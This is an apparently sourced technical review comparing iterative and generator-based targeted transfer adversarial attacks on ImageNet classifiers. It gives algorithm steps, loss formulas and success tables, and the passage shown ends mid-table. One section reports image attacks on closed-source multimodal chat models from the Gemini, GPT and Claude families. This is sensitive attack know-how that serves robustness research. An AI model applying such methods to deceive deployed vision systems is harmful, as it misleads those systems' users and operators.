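# Generator-based and iterative targeted transfer attacks compared under matched conditions

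## Targeted transfer attacks and what a fair comparison holds fixed

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine learning model err. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "grey owl" or "fire truck". A change too faint for a person to notice can make the classifier pick a different class. Some of these changes also work on classifiers they weren't designed for, which is called transferability. This matters for security because an attacker can prepare an image on their own model and then use it against a system they have never inspected.

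A targeted transfer attack tries to make an unseen classifier output a class the attacker chose in advance. Researchers build such attacks either by optimising each image step by step or by training a neural network to produce the alterations. Papers on trained networks reported large leads over step-by-step optimisation, and *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) still describes generative attacks as more transferable. Zhao, Liu and Larson disputed the lead in *On Success and Simplicity* (2020), pointing out that earlier tests had typically stopped the step-by-step attacks after 20 steps or fewer, well before they reached their best results. The size of the lead depends on what each test held equal.

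### The task

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest at the NIPS machine learning conference, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it. Some black-box attackers can send the model trial images and see its outputs. Transfer attackers, who do not use such trials, develop the attack image on a surrogate model, a classifier they can inspect in full. They then submit the image to the victim model, the unseen classifier they want to mislead. In most tests, both models are trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

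Write x for the original image and t for the target class. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

victim(x′) = t, with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The bound ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the most common budget, ε = 16, lets each value change by up to about 6% of that range. Since the attacker has no access to the victim, they cannot check the first condition. They solve the same problem with the surrogate in the victim's place and hope the solution also works on the victim. The targeted success rate is the percentage of altered images that the victim assigns to t.

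Causing any error is much easier than causing a chosen one. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack has 999 acceptable outcomes, while a targeted attack has one. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first extensive study of the targeted case, using 100 ImageNet images and five classifiers. It found that untargeted examples transferred readily, but that targeted examples from the methods of the time "almost never transfer with their target labels". It also found that different models' gradients, the directions in pixel space along which a model's loss changes fastest, were orthogonal to each other. This partly explains the difficulty, because a step that raises the target's score on the surrogate may not raise it on the victim.

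The gap is clearest when researchers measure untargeted and targeted success on the same images. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, ran a standard iterative attack on one classifier, DenseNet-121, and tested the images on another, VGG-19. VGG-19 misclassified 48.6% of them but assigned the chosen class to only 1.4%. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gap with a stronger attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, where the correct label was missing from the returned list for 51 of 100 images and the target appeared for 18. In the NIPS contest, one team won both attack tracks, scoring 0.78 out of 1 for untargeted attacks and 0.40 for targeted ones. Success also varies from image to image. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports a mean expected targeted transfer rate of 0.02, with no starting image above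 0.6.

### Two families of attack

An iterative attack changes an image in small steps. At each step, it computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the surrogate's score for the target class, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises that score, and trims any changes that exceed the budget. The image can overfit to the surrogate and fail to fool other models, so most refinements deliberately disturb the process, for instance by resizing the image at random before each step. The attacker needs only a surrogate and the image, with no training or further data, but must repeat the whole process for each new image.

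The other family trains auxiliary networks first and reuses them. These are usually generators, which take an image and output an altered version. Training keeps the surrogate frozen and adjusts the generator over many thousands of images until its outputs resemble the target class, as measured by the surrogate. Each new image then takes a single pass through the generator. Kurakin and colleagues noted early that training takes extra time but afterwards lets the attacker produce any number of examples with little computation. A single-target generator handles only one class, so ten targets require ten trained networks, whereas a multi-target generator takes the class as an additional input.

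FDA, the attack of Inkawhich and colleagues, has features of both families. It trains small classifiers on the surrogate's internal layers, then optimises each image step by step. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists it among optimisation-based attacks. Zhao and colleagues group it with the generators as "resource-intensive", because both need training and additional data. Their grouping is more useful for comparing the resources that attacks need.

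### Images, targets and victims

Much of the evidence comes from 1,000 images released for development in the NIPS 2017 contest. With a target label assigned to each image, they became the standard "ImageNet-compatible" test set. The organisers wanted images that no public dataset contained, so they collected new ones, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring. The contest used the same images, targets and defences for every entry, drew ε from 4, 8, 12 or 16, and allowed 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images. However, entrants chose their own surrogates, and the time limit applied only to running the submitted program.

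The alternative is the ImageNet validation set, with 50,000 images, 50 per class. Papers on generators and feature-level attacks commonly pair it with the 10-Targets setting, which averages success over ten fixed classes: grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign. Inkawhich and colleagues drew these classes at random, and used only ten because FDA needs a separate classifier for every class at every layer it probes, and training them for all 1,000 classes would have taken a lot of compute.

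*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the TTP generator, kept the ten classes and defined two versions of the test. In the subset-source version, the 450 images altered for each target come from the other nine classes. In the all-source version, 49,950 images per target come from all 999 other classes. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) used both versions to evaluate a later generator.

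Ten classes are a small sample, and the choice affects the results somewhat. Naseer and colleagues repeated their test with 100 targets, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a DenseNet-121 victim. TTP fell from 81.6% to 77.5%, while two older generators each lost more than 13 points. The ranking of the three stayed the same, but the gaps between them widened.

The usual victims are classifiers with different architectures. ResNet and DenseNet have skip connections that carry signals past some of their layers. VGG is a plain stack of layers, and Inception runs filters of several sizes side by side. Newer tests add vision transformers such as Swin, which split the image into patches and relate them to one another. A success rate means little without the victim's name because rates can vary widely between victims. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a basic iterative attack crafted on ResNet-50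 made DenseNet-121 predict the target class for 44.9% of images and Inception-v3 for 3.9%.

### The conditions that a comparison has to match

Two attacks can differ in at least seven respects besides the idea that their inventors want to test.

| Condition | How tests differ |
|---|---|
| Steps | 20 or fewer in many older tests of iterative attacks, 300 in several recent ones; a generator takes none at attack time |
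| Loss | The standard cross-entropy loss, the target's raw score (its logit), or a measure on internal features |
| Perturbation budget | Usually ε = 16 or 8, sometimes 32 |
| Surrogate | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG or Inception, alone or several together |
| Targets and images | An assigned label for each image, a random class, or ten fixed classes; from 100 images to 49,950 per target |
| Computation and data | Work per image, training beforehand, and any images used for that training |
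| Victims and defences | Older or newer designs, with ordinary or attack-resistant training, with or without cleaning of the input |

Two papers could rank the same attacks differently only because they ran the iterative one for different numbers of steps, as an invented example shows. Attack A is iterative and attack B is a trained generator. Both use a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 16, on the same 1,000 images with the same targets, against the same DenseNet-121. B succeeds on 550 images. A succeeds on 300 when stopped after 20 steps, so B leads by 25 percentage points. If A runs for 300 steps and nothing else changes, it succeeds on 650 images and leads by 10 points. B's result stays the same because it makes one pass per image regardless of the step limit.

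The ranking of real attacks can also reverse with the choice of target class. Zhao and colleagues varied how highly the classifier ranked the target class for the unaltered image. When the target was the second-ranked class, an iterative attack using cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and one using the target's logit on 83.8%. When it was the lowest-ranked class, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. The logit attack was already ahead at the tenth-ranked class. Testing only easy targets would therefore have favoured the cross-entropy attack, which is weaker for most targets.

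Success rates also need checking, because papers calculate them over different sets of images. Inkawhich and colleagues count only images that both surrogate and victim classify correctly before the attack. The survey by Gu and colleagues defines the fooling rate over only the altered images that already mislead the surrogate. If an attack reaches its target on the surrogate for 500 of 1,000 images, and 250 of those also reach it on the victim, the attack scores 50% by the survey's definition but 25% as a share of all the images.

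Naming the victim model does not fully specify a test, because the preprocessing can still vary. A deployed classifier normally resizes and crops its input, but many tests skip this step. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) restored it and found that the victims' average accuracy under a simple untargeted attack rose from 86.2% to 87.8%. Tests that skip this step therefore slightly overstate the attack's strength.

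A comparison counts as matched here if both attacks share the perturbation budget, surrogate, images, targets and victims, and the paper reports the computation each attack used. Matching all seven rows of the table is a stricter standard that no published test appears to meet. Zhao and colleagues came close when they compared an iterative attack with TTP using the same surrogates, budgets, targets and images. They used two undefended victims and did not equalize computation or training data.

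*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent benchmark, covering eight ordinary classifiers, four of them transformers, and five defences. It uses the 1,000 contest images at ε = 16 and gives iterative targeted attacks 300 steps. But it ranks generators and iterative attacks in separate tables, and Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks directly across categories may mislead. They also ask future authors to report the computing resources used, which many papers leave out.

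Li and colleagues compared five generator methods with a 100-step iterative attack, using the same ResNet-152 surrogate, 5,000 images, ε = 8 and ten victims. The iterative attack cut the victims' average accuracy to 31.1%, compared with 52.9% for the best generator and 77.9% for TTP. This is a large gap in favour of iterative optimisation, on a more varied set of victims than most papers use. It does not settle which family is better at targeted attacks, because accuracy measures only whether the victim was wrong. An image that TTP pushes into an unintended class counts as much as one that reaches the target.

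## The iterative baseline with a logit loss and many steps

The Logit attack of Zhao and colleagues is a common baseline in recent papers. It combines three existing techniques for improving transfer, replaces the usual loss with a simpler one, and runs for 300 steps instead of 20 or fewer. Using only the simpler loss or only the extra steps brings a modest gain, but using both nearly triples the success rate of transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

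### One step of the attack

The attack starts from the original image, x′₀ = x, and repeats six operations.

1. Resize: with a fixed probability, the attacker resizes the current image x′ᵢ by a random amount and pads it. Call the result R(x′ᵢ).
2. Compute the gradient: Gᵢ = ∇J(R(x′ᵢ), t), where J is a loss that falls as the surrogate moves towards the target class t. The gradient has one number per pixel value.
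3. Smooth: Sᵢ = W ∗ Gᵢ, where the small kernel W blends each number with its neighbours. This approximates the average gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image.
4. Add momentum: gᵢ₊₁ = μgᵢ + Sᵢ / ‖Sᵢ‖₁. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Dividing by ‖Sᵢ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, gives every step's gradient the same overall size.
5. Take a sign step: x′ᵢ₊₁ = x′ᵢ − α · sign(gᵢ₊₁). Each pixel value moves up or down by exactly α, however large or small its entry in g.
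6. Clip: the attacker pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.

The combination of translation-invariant smoothing, momentum and diverse inputs (the random resizing) is called TMDI. Zhao and colleagues give a separate formula for each technique. The order above follows the pseudocode in *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) for a variant of the same attack.

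Zhao and colleagues set α = 2, ε = 16 and a kernel size of 5, and ran 300 steps on the 1,000 contest images with their assigned targets. With these settings, a pixel value can reach the edge of its budget in eight steps, but 20 steps can still be too few because early gradients can point the wrong way. For example, a pixel value of 120 can range from 104 to 136. If the first eight steps lower it to 104 and later gradients push it up to 136, the reversal takes another 16 steps, for a total of 24. Larger steps would make the reversal faster, but success barely changed when Zhao and colleagues varied the step size.

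They also tested the three techniques one at a time, with the standard cross-entropy loss. Random resizing alone gave substantial targeted success, while smoothing or momentum alone hardly improved on the plain attack. All three together did best. Earlier attempts at targeted transfer with simple iterative attacks had used only momentum. Their explanation is that resizing draws new random settings at every step, which favours changes that work on many versions of the image and so depend less on the quirks of the surrogate. The smoothing kernel stays fixed, and momentum steadies the direction of the updates without making it more accurate. If this is right, it also helps to explain why the number of steps matters so much, because an attack that stops after 20 steps has used at most 20 resized versions.

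### Cross-entropy, the logit loss and temperature

A classifier turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

J = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

∂J/∂zₜ = −1 + exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ) = pₜ − 1.

When the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.5, the derivative is −0.5. At 0.99 it is −0.01, fifty times smaller. The logit loss keeps only the first term, J = −zₜ, so its derivative is −1 at any probability. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is why the logit loss transfers better. Under cross-entropy, pₜ soon approaches 1, the gradient vanishes and further steps achieve little, whereas further steps with the logit loss can keep raising the target logit.

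*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined the same problem through the margin, the gap between the target's logit and those of its rivals. With only two classes, the target's probability is pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) for a margin m, so a margin of 6 gives pₜ = 0.998. The paper tracked 50 images through an attack on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the margin grew quickly in the first few steps and levelled off, and then the logits of the target and its rivals drifted down together. The logit loss kept raising both the target's logit and the margin, although the rivals' logits rose too.

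To fix this, they kept cross-entropy but divided every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. The derivative becomes (p̂ₜ − 1) / T, where p̂ₜ is the softened probability. For two classes and a margin of 10, cross-entropy without the temperature gives a derivative of about −0.000045. At T = 5 the scaled margin is 2, so p̂ₜ falls to 0.88 and the derivative is about −0.024, roughly 500 times larger. If the attack stalls once the scaled margin reaches v, the original margin can now grow to T × v before the attack stalls.

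A very high temperature turns cross-entropy into the logit loss. Write each logit as zⱼ = wⱼ · φ + bⱼ, where φ is the image's representation in the surrogate's last hidden layer, wⱼ the weight vector for class j and bⱼ a constant. The gradient with respect to φ is then

−Σⱼ p̂ⱼ (wₜ − wⱼ) / T.

As T grows, all 1,000 probabilities approach 1/1000. The weight vectors average to roughly zero, which leaves a gradient of −wₜ / T. The logit loss has gradient −wₜ, which points in the same direction, and a sign step removes the factor 1/T.

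Weng and colleagues measured success after 300 steps at each temperature, averaging five runs:

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (%) | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5 | 6.2 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 (standard) | 42.7 | 18.4 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7 | 36.1 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8 | 47.5 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3 | 46.2 |
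| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 72.3 | 44.7 |
| Logit | 71.8 | 43.5 |

At T = 100, the results almost match those of the logit loss, as the derivation predicts. The best temperatures, between 5 and 10, beat the logit loss by about six points, so the Logit attack is a strong baseline but can be improved by changing the loss. Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits at each step by the gap between the two highest. This removes the need to choose a temperature and keeps the target's softened probability below 0.73 once the target has the highest logit. This method reached 76.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

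### Testing the vanishing-gradient explanation

There is a difficulty with the explanation that Zhao and colleagues give. A sign step discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel moves by 2 whether the derivative is −0.5 or −0.01. Writing out the whole cross-entropy gradient makes the point clearer:

∇J = −(1 − pₜ) · [∇zₜ − Σⱼ qⱼ∇zⱼ], where qⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pₜ) and the sum is over all classes except t.

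The vanishing factor, (1 − pₜ), is positive and the same for every pixel, so it can't change any gradient sign. The paper's momentum formula also divides it out by scaling every gradient to the same total size. Rounding errors aside, an attack on one surrogate that followed the published formulas exactly would take the same path if (1 − pₜ) never shrank.

The loss can still matter in two ways, one of which is the direction of the step. The logit loss follows ∇zₜ alone, while cross-entropy also subtracts a weighted average of the rivals' gradients, with most of the weight on the strongest rivals. If two rivals have logits of 12 and 9, the first gets 95% of their combined weight at T = 1 and 65% at T = 5. Temperature therefore changes the direction of the step as well as its size.

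The other is momentum without the division. The pseudocode of Zeng and colleagues adds each new smoothed gradient to the running total, so early gradients, computed when pₜ was small, outweigh later ones. Suppose the first five gradients each contribute +1 to some pixel's total. Once pₜ reaches 0.99, a gradient of the opposite sign contributes only −0.01, so it takes 500 of them to cancel the first five, and the total can't change sign within 300 steps. Under the logit loss, five opposite gradients cancel the total and a sixth reverses it.

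One experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears on whether the logit loss's advantage comes from gradient size or direction. They started from random noise, let the perturbation grow without a bound, and removed momentum because it hurt performance in this setting. With sign steps and no momentum, gradient size cannot affect the result. The logit loss still beat cross-entropy by 84.1% to 69.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and by 74.2% to 54.1% on VGG-16. Gradient direction must therefore account for part of the advantage, at least when the perturbation is unbounded.

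The Carlini-Wagner loss provides a test of size. It is an older loss that also works on logits and, in its usual form, is

J = max(maxⱼ≠ₜ zⱼ − zₜ, −κ).

This loss raises the target's logit and lowers that of the strongest rival until the margin between them reaches κ. Until then, its gradient keeps its full strength even as pₜ approaches 1, yet Zhao and colleagues found it consistently worse than the logit loss at every κ they tried. Early in the run, it was worse even than cross-entropy. In an earlier draft, they put the shortfall at 20% on average for a ResNet-50 surrogate. They suggest that lowering the other classes' logits is unnecessary and may limit how high the target's logit can go.

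A constant gradient is therefore not enough, but it does seem to help. Cross-entropy at T = 0.5 puts nearly all its rival weight on the strongest rival, so its direction is almost that of Carlini-Wagner. If only direction mattered, the two should score about the same. Averaged over the three victims of a ResNet-50 surrogate, cross-entropy at T = 0.5 reached 11.0% in Weng and colleagues' tests, and the logit loss reached 48.2% in Zhao and colleagues'. If Carlini-Wagner falls 20% short of the logit loss, it still scores at least 28%, whether the 20% means percentage points or a fifth of the rate. The two figures come from different papers, and the draft gives no step count for its 20%, so this comparison is suggestive at best. But the gap would make sense if the programs behind these results add up gradients without dividing by their size, as in the pseudocode of Zeng and colleagues. Running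 both forms of momentum with the same loss would settle the question with little compute.

The temperature results also complicate the claim that pushing rivals down is unnecessary. At T = 5 the attack beats the logit loss while still lowering the rivals' logits, with the push spread over more of them. Another attack, SupHigh, raises the target's logit and lowers the original class's. It also lowers the logits of other high-scoring classes, but uses only the part of that push perpendicular to the main direction. Zeng and colleagues measured 74.2% for SupHigh and 70.0% for the Logit attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 200 steps. Lowering rivals seems to hurt mainly when the whole push falls on one of them.

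Po+Trip is an earlier loss meant to fix the vanishing gradient. It measures the distance between the surrogate's normalised logits and the target in a curved space, where the gradient grows as the image nears the target. A second term, the triplet loss, pushes the image away from its original class. Zhao and colleagues attribute its weaker results to gradients so large that the attack overshoots. But sign steps all have the same length, so large gradients can't cause overshooting by making the steps larger. Large late gradients could still do harm if momentum accumulates gradients without normalising them, because the last few would then outweigh the rest.

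### Success at 20, 100 and 300 steps

Whatever the mechanism, the practical effect is large. Zhao and colleagues recorded the targeted success rate at three points in the same attack, with TMDI throughout:

| Surrogate and victim | Loss | 20 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) | 300 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| | Po+Trip | 26.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
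| | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 13.1 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| | Po+Trip | 10.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| | Logit | 17.2 | 39.7 | 43.7 |

In the first pair, changing only the loss at 20 steps adds 2.4 percentage points, and changing only the number of steps with cross-entropy adds 15.7. Changing both adds 45.6, far more than the sum of the two. A researcher who tried the logit loss for 20 steps would have seen little reason to keep it, and one who ran cross-entropy for 300 steps would have concluded that iterative attacks level off at around 43%. An older paper that beat a 20-step cross-entropy attack therefore beat a baseline of about 27% on this pair, although the same surrogate could reach more than 70% with both changes.

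Weng and colleagues repeated these tests five times and got averages within two or three points of the originals. For the Logit attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, they report 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8%. They built on the code that Zhao and colleagues released, so the agreement shows that the numbers are stable from run to run but is weaker evidence that a fresh implementation would reproduce them.

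The pattern also holds on harder victims, though success rates are lower. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the Logit attack's success rate rose from 3.0% at 20 steps to 9.4% at 300, while cross-entropy's rose from 2.4% to 4.1%. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are much poorer surrogates than the two in the table, whichever loss the attacker uses.

Stopping early can also reverse a ranking. Zhao and colleagues ran an ensemble test, in which the attacker optimises against several surrogates at once. They held out each of three Inception-type models and three ResNets in turn as the victim, and the surrogates included close relatives of the victim. After 20 steps, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy on all six victims, averaging 56.8% to cross-entropy's 51.6%. After 100 steps, it lost on all six, averaging 84.4% to cross-entropy's 87.7%.

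The 20-step result correctly showed that Po+Trip starts faster in this setting, but readers would take it as a measure of how strong the attack can become. Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern with a loss based on the angle between the image's representation and the target's weight vector. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, this loss led cross-entropy at T = 5 after 20 steps (38.9% to 33.3%) but trailed it after 300 (77.2% to 77.8%).

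The same ensemble test also separates the losses poorly, and more steps make this worse. By 100 steps the Logit attack averaged 88.1%, only 0.4 points above cross-entropy, because every loss was approaching the ceiling. When Zhao and colleagues removed models related to the victim from the ensemble, the logit loss again led by a wide margin, and Po+Trip came last on some victims. A test needs enough steps for the attacks to converge and must be hard enough that their results still differ.

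The habit of stopping at 20 steps came from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. Nobody noticed from the surrogate that targeted attacks need more steps, because both the logit and the cross-entropy attack succeed in making the surrogate predict the target. The difference appears only in the target's rank and confidence on the victim model, so an attacker who stops once the surrogate predicts the target will stop too soon. Zhao and colleagues add that a real attacker has no reason to accept a low limit, and that capping an attack at fewer than several thousand steps is unrealistic. This is a fair point about security, but it leaves open how to compare attacks that need very different amounts of computation.

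Zhao and colleagues also used the Logit attack to produce reusable perturbations, closer to a generator's output. They started from a uniform grey image, ran 300 steps for each of the 1,000 classes, and added each resulting perturbation to all 1,000 test images. For ResNet-50, these perturbations produced the target class on 22.8% of images, compared with 9.2% using cross-entropy. This rate is low compared with attacking each image separately, but the method required no training images.

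### Beyond 300 steps

Zhao and colleagues chose 300 steps to ensure convergence. That was more than enough for cross-entropy and Po+Trip, but the Logit attack was still improving. When transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it gained 9.2 points between 100 and 300 steps, so its figures at 300 may slightly understate what it could achieve with more steps.

More steps do not always help, however. Po+Trip's success rate fell from 8.3% at 100 steps to 7.7% at 300 when attacking VGG-16 from DenseNet-121. The decline was larger in tests on commercial multimodal models, which are chat systems that accept images as well as text. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked six of them, two each from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. The average success rate rose from 69.5%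 at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and recovered to 84.5% at 500.

This attack differs from the Logit attack in most respects. It moves the image's internal features towards those of a chosen target picture, rather than aiming for a target class. It uses five image encoders as surrogates and a step size of 1. The attack succeeds if another language model judges the victim's descriptions of the altered image and the target picture to be similar enough.

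The test used only 100 image pairs per victim, so the fall from 300 to 400 steps amounts to 18 outcomes out of 600. All six victims declined between those two points, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation. But at 500 steps two of them did better than at 300, one did the same and three did worse. The evidence for the 16-point gain up to 300 steps is much stronger than the evidence for the dip after it. An attack can overfit to its surrogates if it runs long enough, and the dip that Jia and colleagues measured may be the start of that or only noise on a plateau.

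## Feature-level and generator attacks and the lead they first reported

The feature-level and generator papers of 2020 and 2021 compared their attacks with much weaker baselines than the Logit attack. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the best feature-level attack led its iterative baseline by 55 percentage points, and the TTP generator led its strongest iterative baseline by 62. The feature-level baseline ran for 10 steps, and TTP's baselines probably ran for 10 or 20. An older generator with an ordinary cross-entropy loss already achieved most of TTP's lead.

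### The Feature Distribution Attack

The Logit attack works on the surrogate's last layer. The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) works on a middle layer, on the theory that different classifiers represent objects similarly there, while their last layers are more specific to each model. Inkawhich and colleagues carry out FDA in three stages.

1. Choose a layer l and a target class t. Run ImageNet training images through the surrogate as far as that layer and keep the layer's output, fₗ(x).
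2. Train a small binary classifier, or probe, to estimate from fₗ(x) the probability that the image belongs to class t. The surrogate's own weights stay fixed.
3. Attach the probe to the surrogate in place of the later layers, and alter the image by repeated gradient steps until the probe gives the target a high probability.

The best version of the attack maximises

p(t | fₗ(x′)) + η · ‖fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖₂ / ‖fₗ(x)‖₂.

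The first term is the probe's output. The second measures how far the features have moved from their original values, with a weight η of only 0.000001. In a test with random targets from all 1,000 classes, the second term still raised the ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 transfer success rate from 12.6% to 24.3%. A momentum attack on the output layer reached 2.9% in the same test. The second term probably helps despite its small weight because the first term's gradient vanishes once the probe is nearly certain, and the attack's momentum formula then scales up whatever gradient remains, however small.

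The choice of layer strongly affects how well the attack works. Attacks on early layers caused many errors but seldom produced the target class, and attacks on the last layers transferred poorly. Inkawhich and colleagues compared the probes' outputs with the surrogate's final output and found that agreement rose sharply just after the best layer. They concluded that this layer already separates the classes but isn't yet specific to the model. Each surrogate's best layer was the same for every victim, so an attacker can find it by testing on a second model of their own.

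Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, extended FDA to several layers and added the surrogate's own output. The extended attack, FDA(N)+xent, maximises

Σₗ λₗ [ p(t | fₗ(x′)) + η · Dₗ ] − γ · H(x′, t).

Here N is the number of layers, Dₗ is the relative change in features from the first formula, and H is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the target. Each layer weight λₗ is 1/N, and the cross-entropy weight γ is 0.0001. The layers were chosen by a greedy search, which started with the best single layer and repeatedly added the one that helped most, up to five layers, where the gains levelled off.

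The two extensions contributed about equally from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, where each figure averages 75,000 attacks:

| Targeted success (%) | One layer | Five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without cross-entropy | 19.4 | 38.6 |
| With cross-entropy | 40.3 | 57.9 |

The momentum baseline reached 3.0%. The cross-entropy term helps because the original attack often fails to reach the target class even on the surrogate. A probe on a middle layer can assign the target almost 100% probability while the surrogate's last layers still score another class higher. So the strongest feature-level attack also depends on the output layer.

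The 57.9% figure is slightly inflated because Inkawhich and colleagues chose the ResNet-50 layers by testing on DenseNet-121, though with a separate set of 200 images. With the same layers, the attack reached 51.6% on ResNet-152, 43.5% on VGG-16 and 22.9% on MobileNet-v2, a small classifier designed for phones. The momentum baseline reached 3.2%, 1.5% and 0.1% on these models, so tuning on DenseNet-121 can't explain the lead.

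Middle layers were most useful when the surrogate and the victim had different sets of classes. One test used a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes as the surrogate and a DenseNet-121 trained to sort part of ImageNet into 15 broad classes as the victim. The momentum attack succeeded on 3.3% of images and the five-layer attack on 45.5%. Adding cross-entropy to the five-layer attack lowered its success rate to 36.3%, presumably because the two models' output classes divide up images so differently. Most published comparisons use ImageNet's 1,000 classes for both models, which leaves out a situation that favours feature-level attacks.

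### How TTP trains its generator

TTP learns one target class at a time. Naseer and colleagues train it with 50,000 source images of any kind, 1,300 real images of the target class, and a frozen surrogate model. Each training round has six steps.

1. Generate: the generator takes a source image x and outputs a new image, G(x), with no limit on the changes.
2. Smooth and clip: a 3 × 3 Gaussian kernel W blurs the output, and clipping brings each pixel value back within the budget: x′ = min(x + ε, max(W ∗ G(x), x − ε)). A further clip keeps the values in the valid range for an image.
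3. Match the target pictures: the surrogate processes the altered image and a real picture of the target class. Softmax turns the two outputs into class probabilities, P for the altered image and Q for the real one. The loss is KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P).
4. Repeat with an augmented copy: the generator also alters a copy of the source image after a random rotation, crop, flip or colour change. The same loss compares this altered copy with the target pictures.
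5. Match the neighbourhoods: a third loss compares how similar the images in a batch are to one another, as explained below.
6. Update: the optimiser adjusts the generator to reduce the sum of the three losses. The surrogate does not change.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ), is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. Its value can change when P and Q are swapped, so Naseer and colleagues add KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P). Suppose the surrogate gives a real image of a fire truck a probability of 0.9 for "fire truck" and 0.06 for "tow truck". The loss then falls as the surrogate's probabilities for an altered image of an owl approach the same pattern, including the small probability for "tow truck".

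The neighbourhood loss compares two tables of similarities. One holds the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for every altered image and every altered copy in the batch. The other holds the similarities between the real target pictures. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and KL divergence in both directions measures how much the tables differ. The loss is meant to make the altered images vary among themselves about as much as the target pictures do.

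Like random resizing in an iterative attack, the augmented copies are meant to make the pattern depend less on the quirks of one surrogate. After training, the generator needs no target pictures or augmentation.

### Generators that take the class as an input

Ten targets require ten TTP generators. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) avoided this with C-GSP, a multi-target generator. C-GSP takes the target class as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a 1 in the target's position. A small network turns the vector into a code, which the generator attaches to every position in its internal representation of the image. Training draws a random target for each image and uses ordinary cross-entropy. The generator keeps the perturbation within the budget by passing its raw output f through a smooth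 function, δ = ε · tanh(f), rather than by clipping. Success falls as one network handles more classes, so Yang and colleagues covered all 1,000 with 20 networks of 50 classes each. They gave each network dissimilar classes because similar ones interfered with one another during training.

CGNC, a later generator, replaces the one-hot vector with a text description. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, put each class name into the phrase "a photo of a ..." and encoded it with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The generator receives this encoding both alongside the image and through cross-attention layers, which let different parts of the image draw on the text to different degrees. From ResNet-152 to DenseNet-201, a version with one-hot vectors and no cross-attention reached 74.7%. Switching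 to text raised this to 76.0%, and adding cross-attention raised it to 82.7%. Most of the gain came with the cross-attention layers, although Fang and colleagues did not test those layers with one-hot vectors.

### The lead in the original tables

Naseer and colleagues compared TTP with five iterative attacks and two older generators, GAP and CDA. GAP is trained with cross-entropy, and CDA with a relativistic form of cross-entropy that scores the altered image relative to the original. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for a ResNet-50 surrogate at ε = 16, averaged over the ten fixed targets with 49,950 images per target.

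| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 1.38 | 0.92 | 1.86 | 1.89 |
| Momentum | 3.37 | 1.58 | 3.39 | 3.17 |
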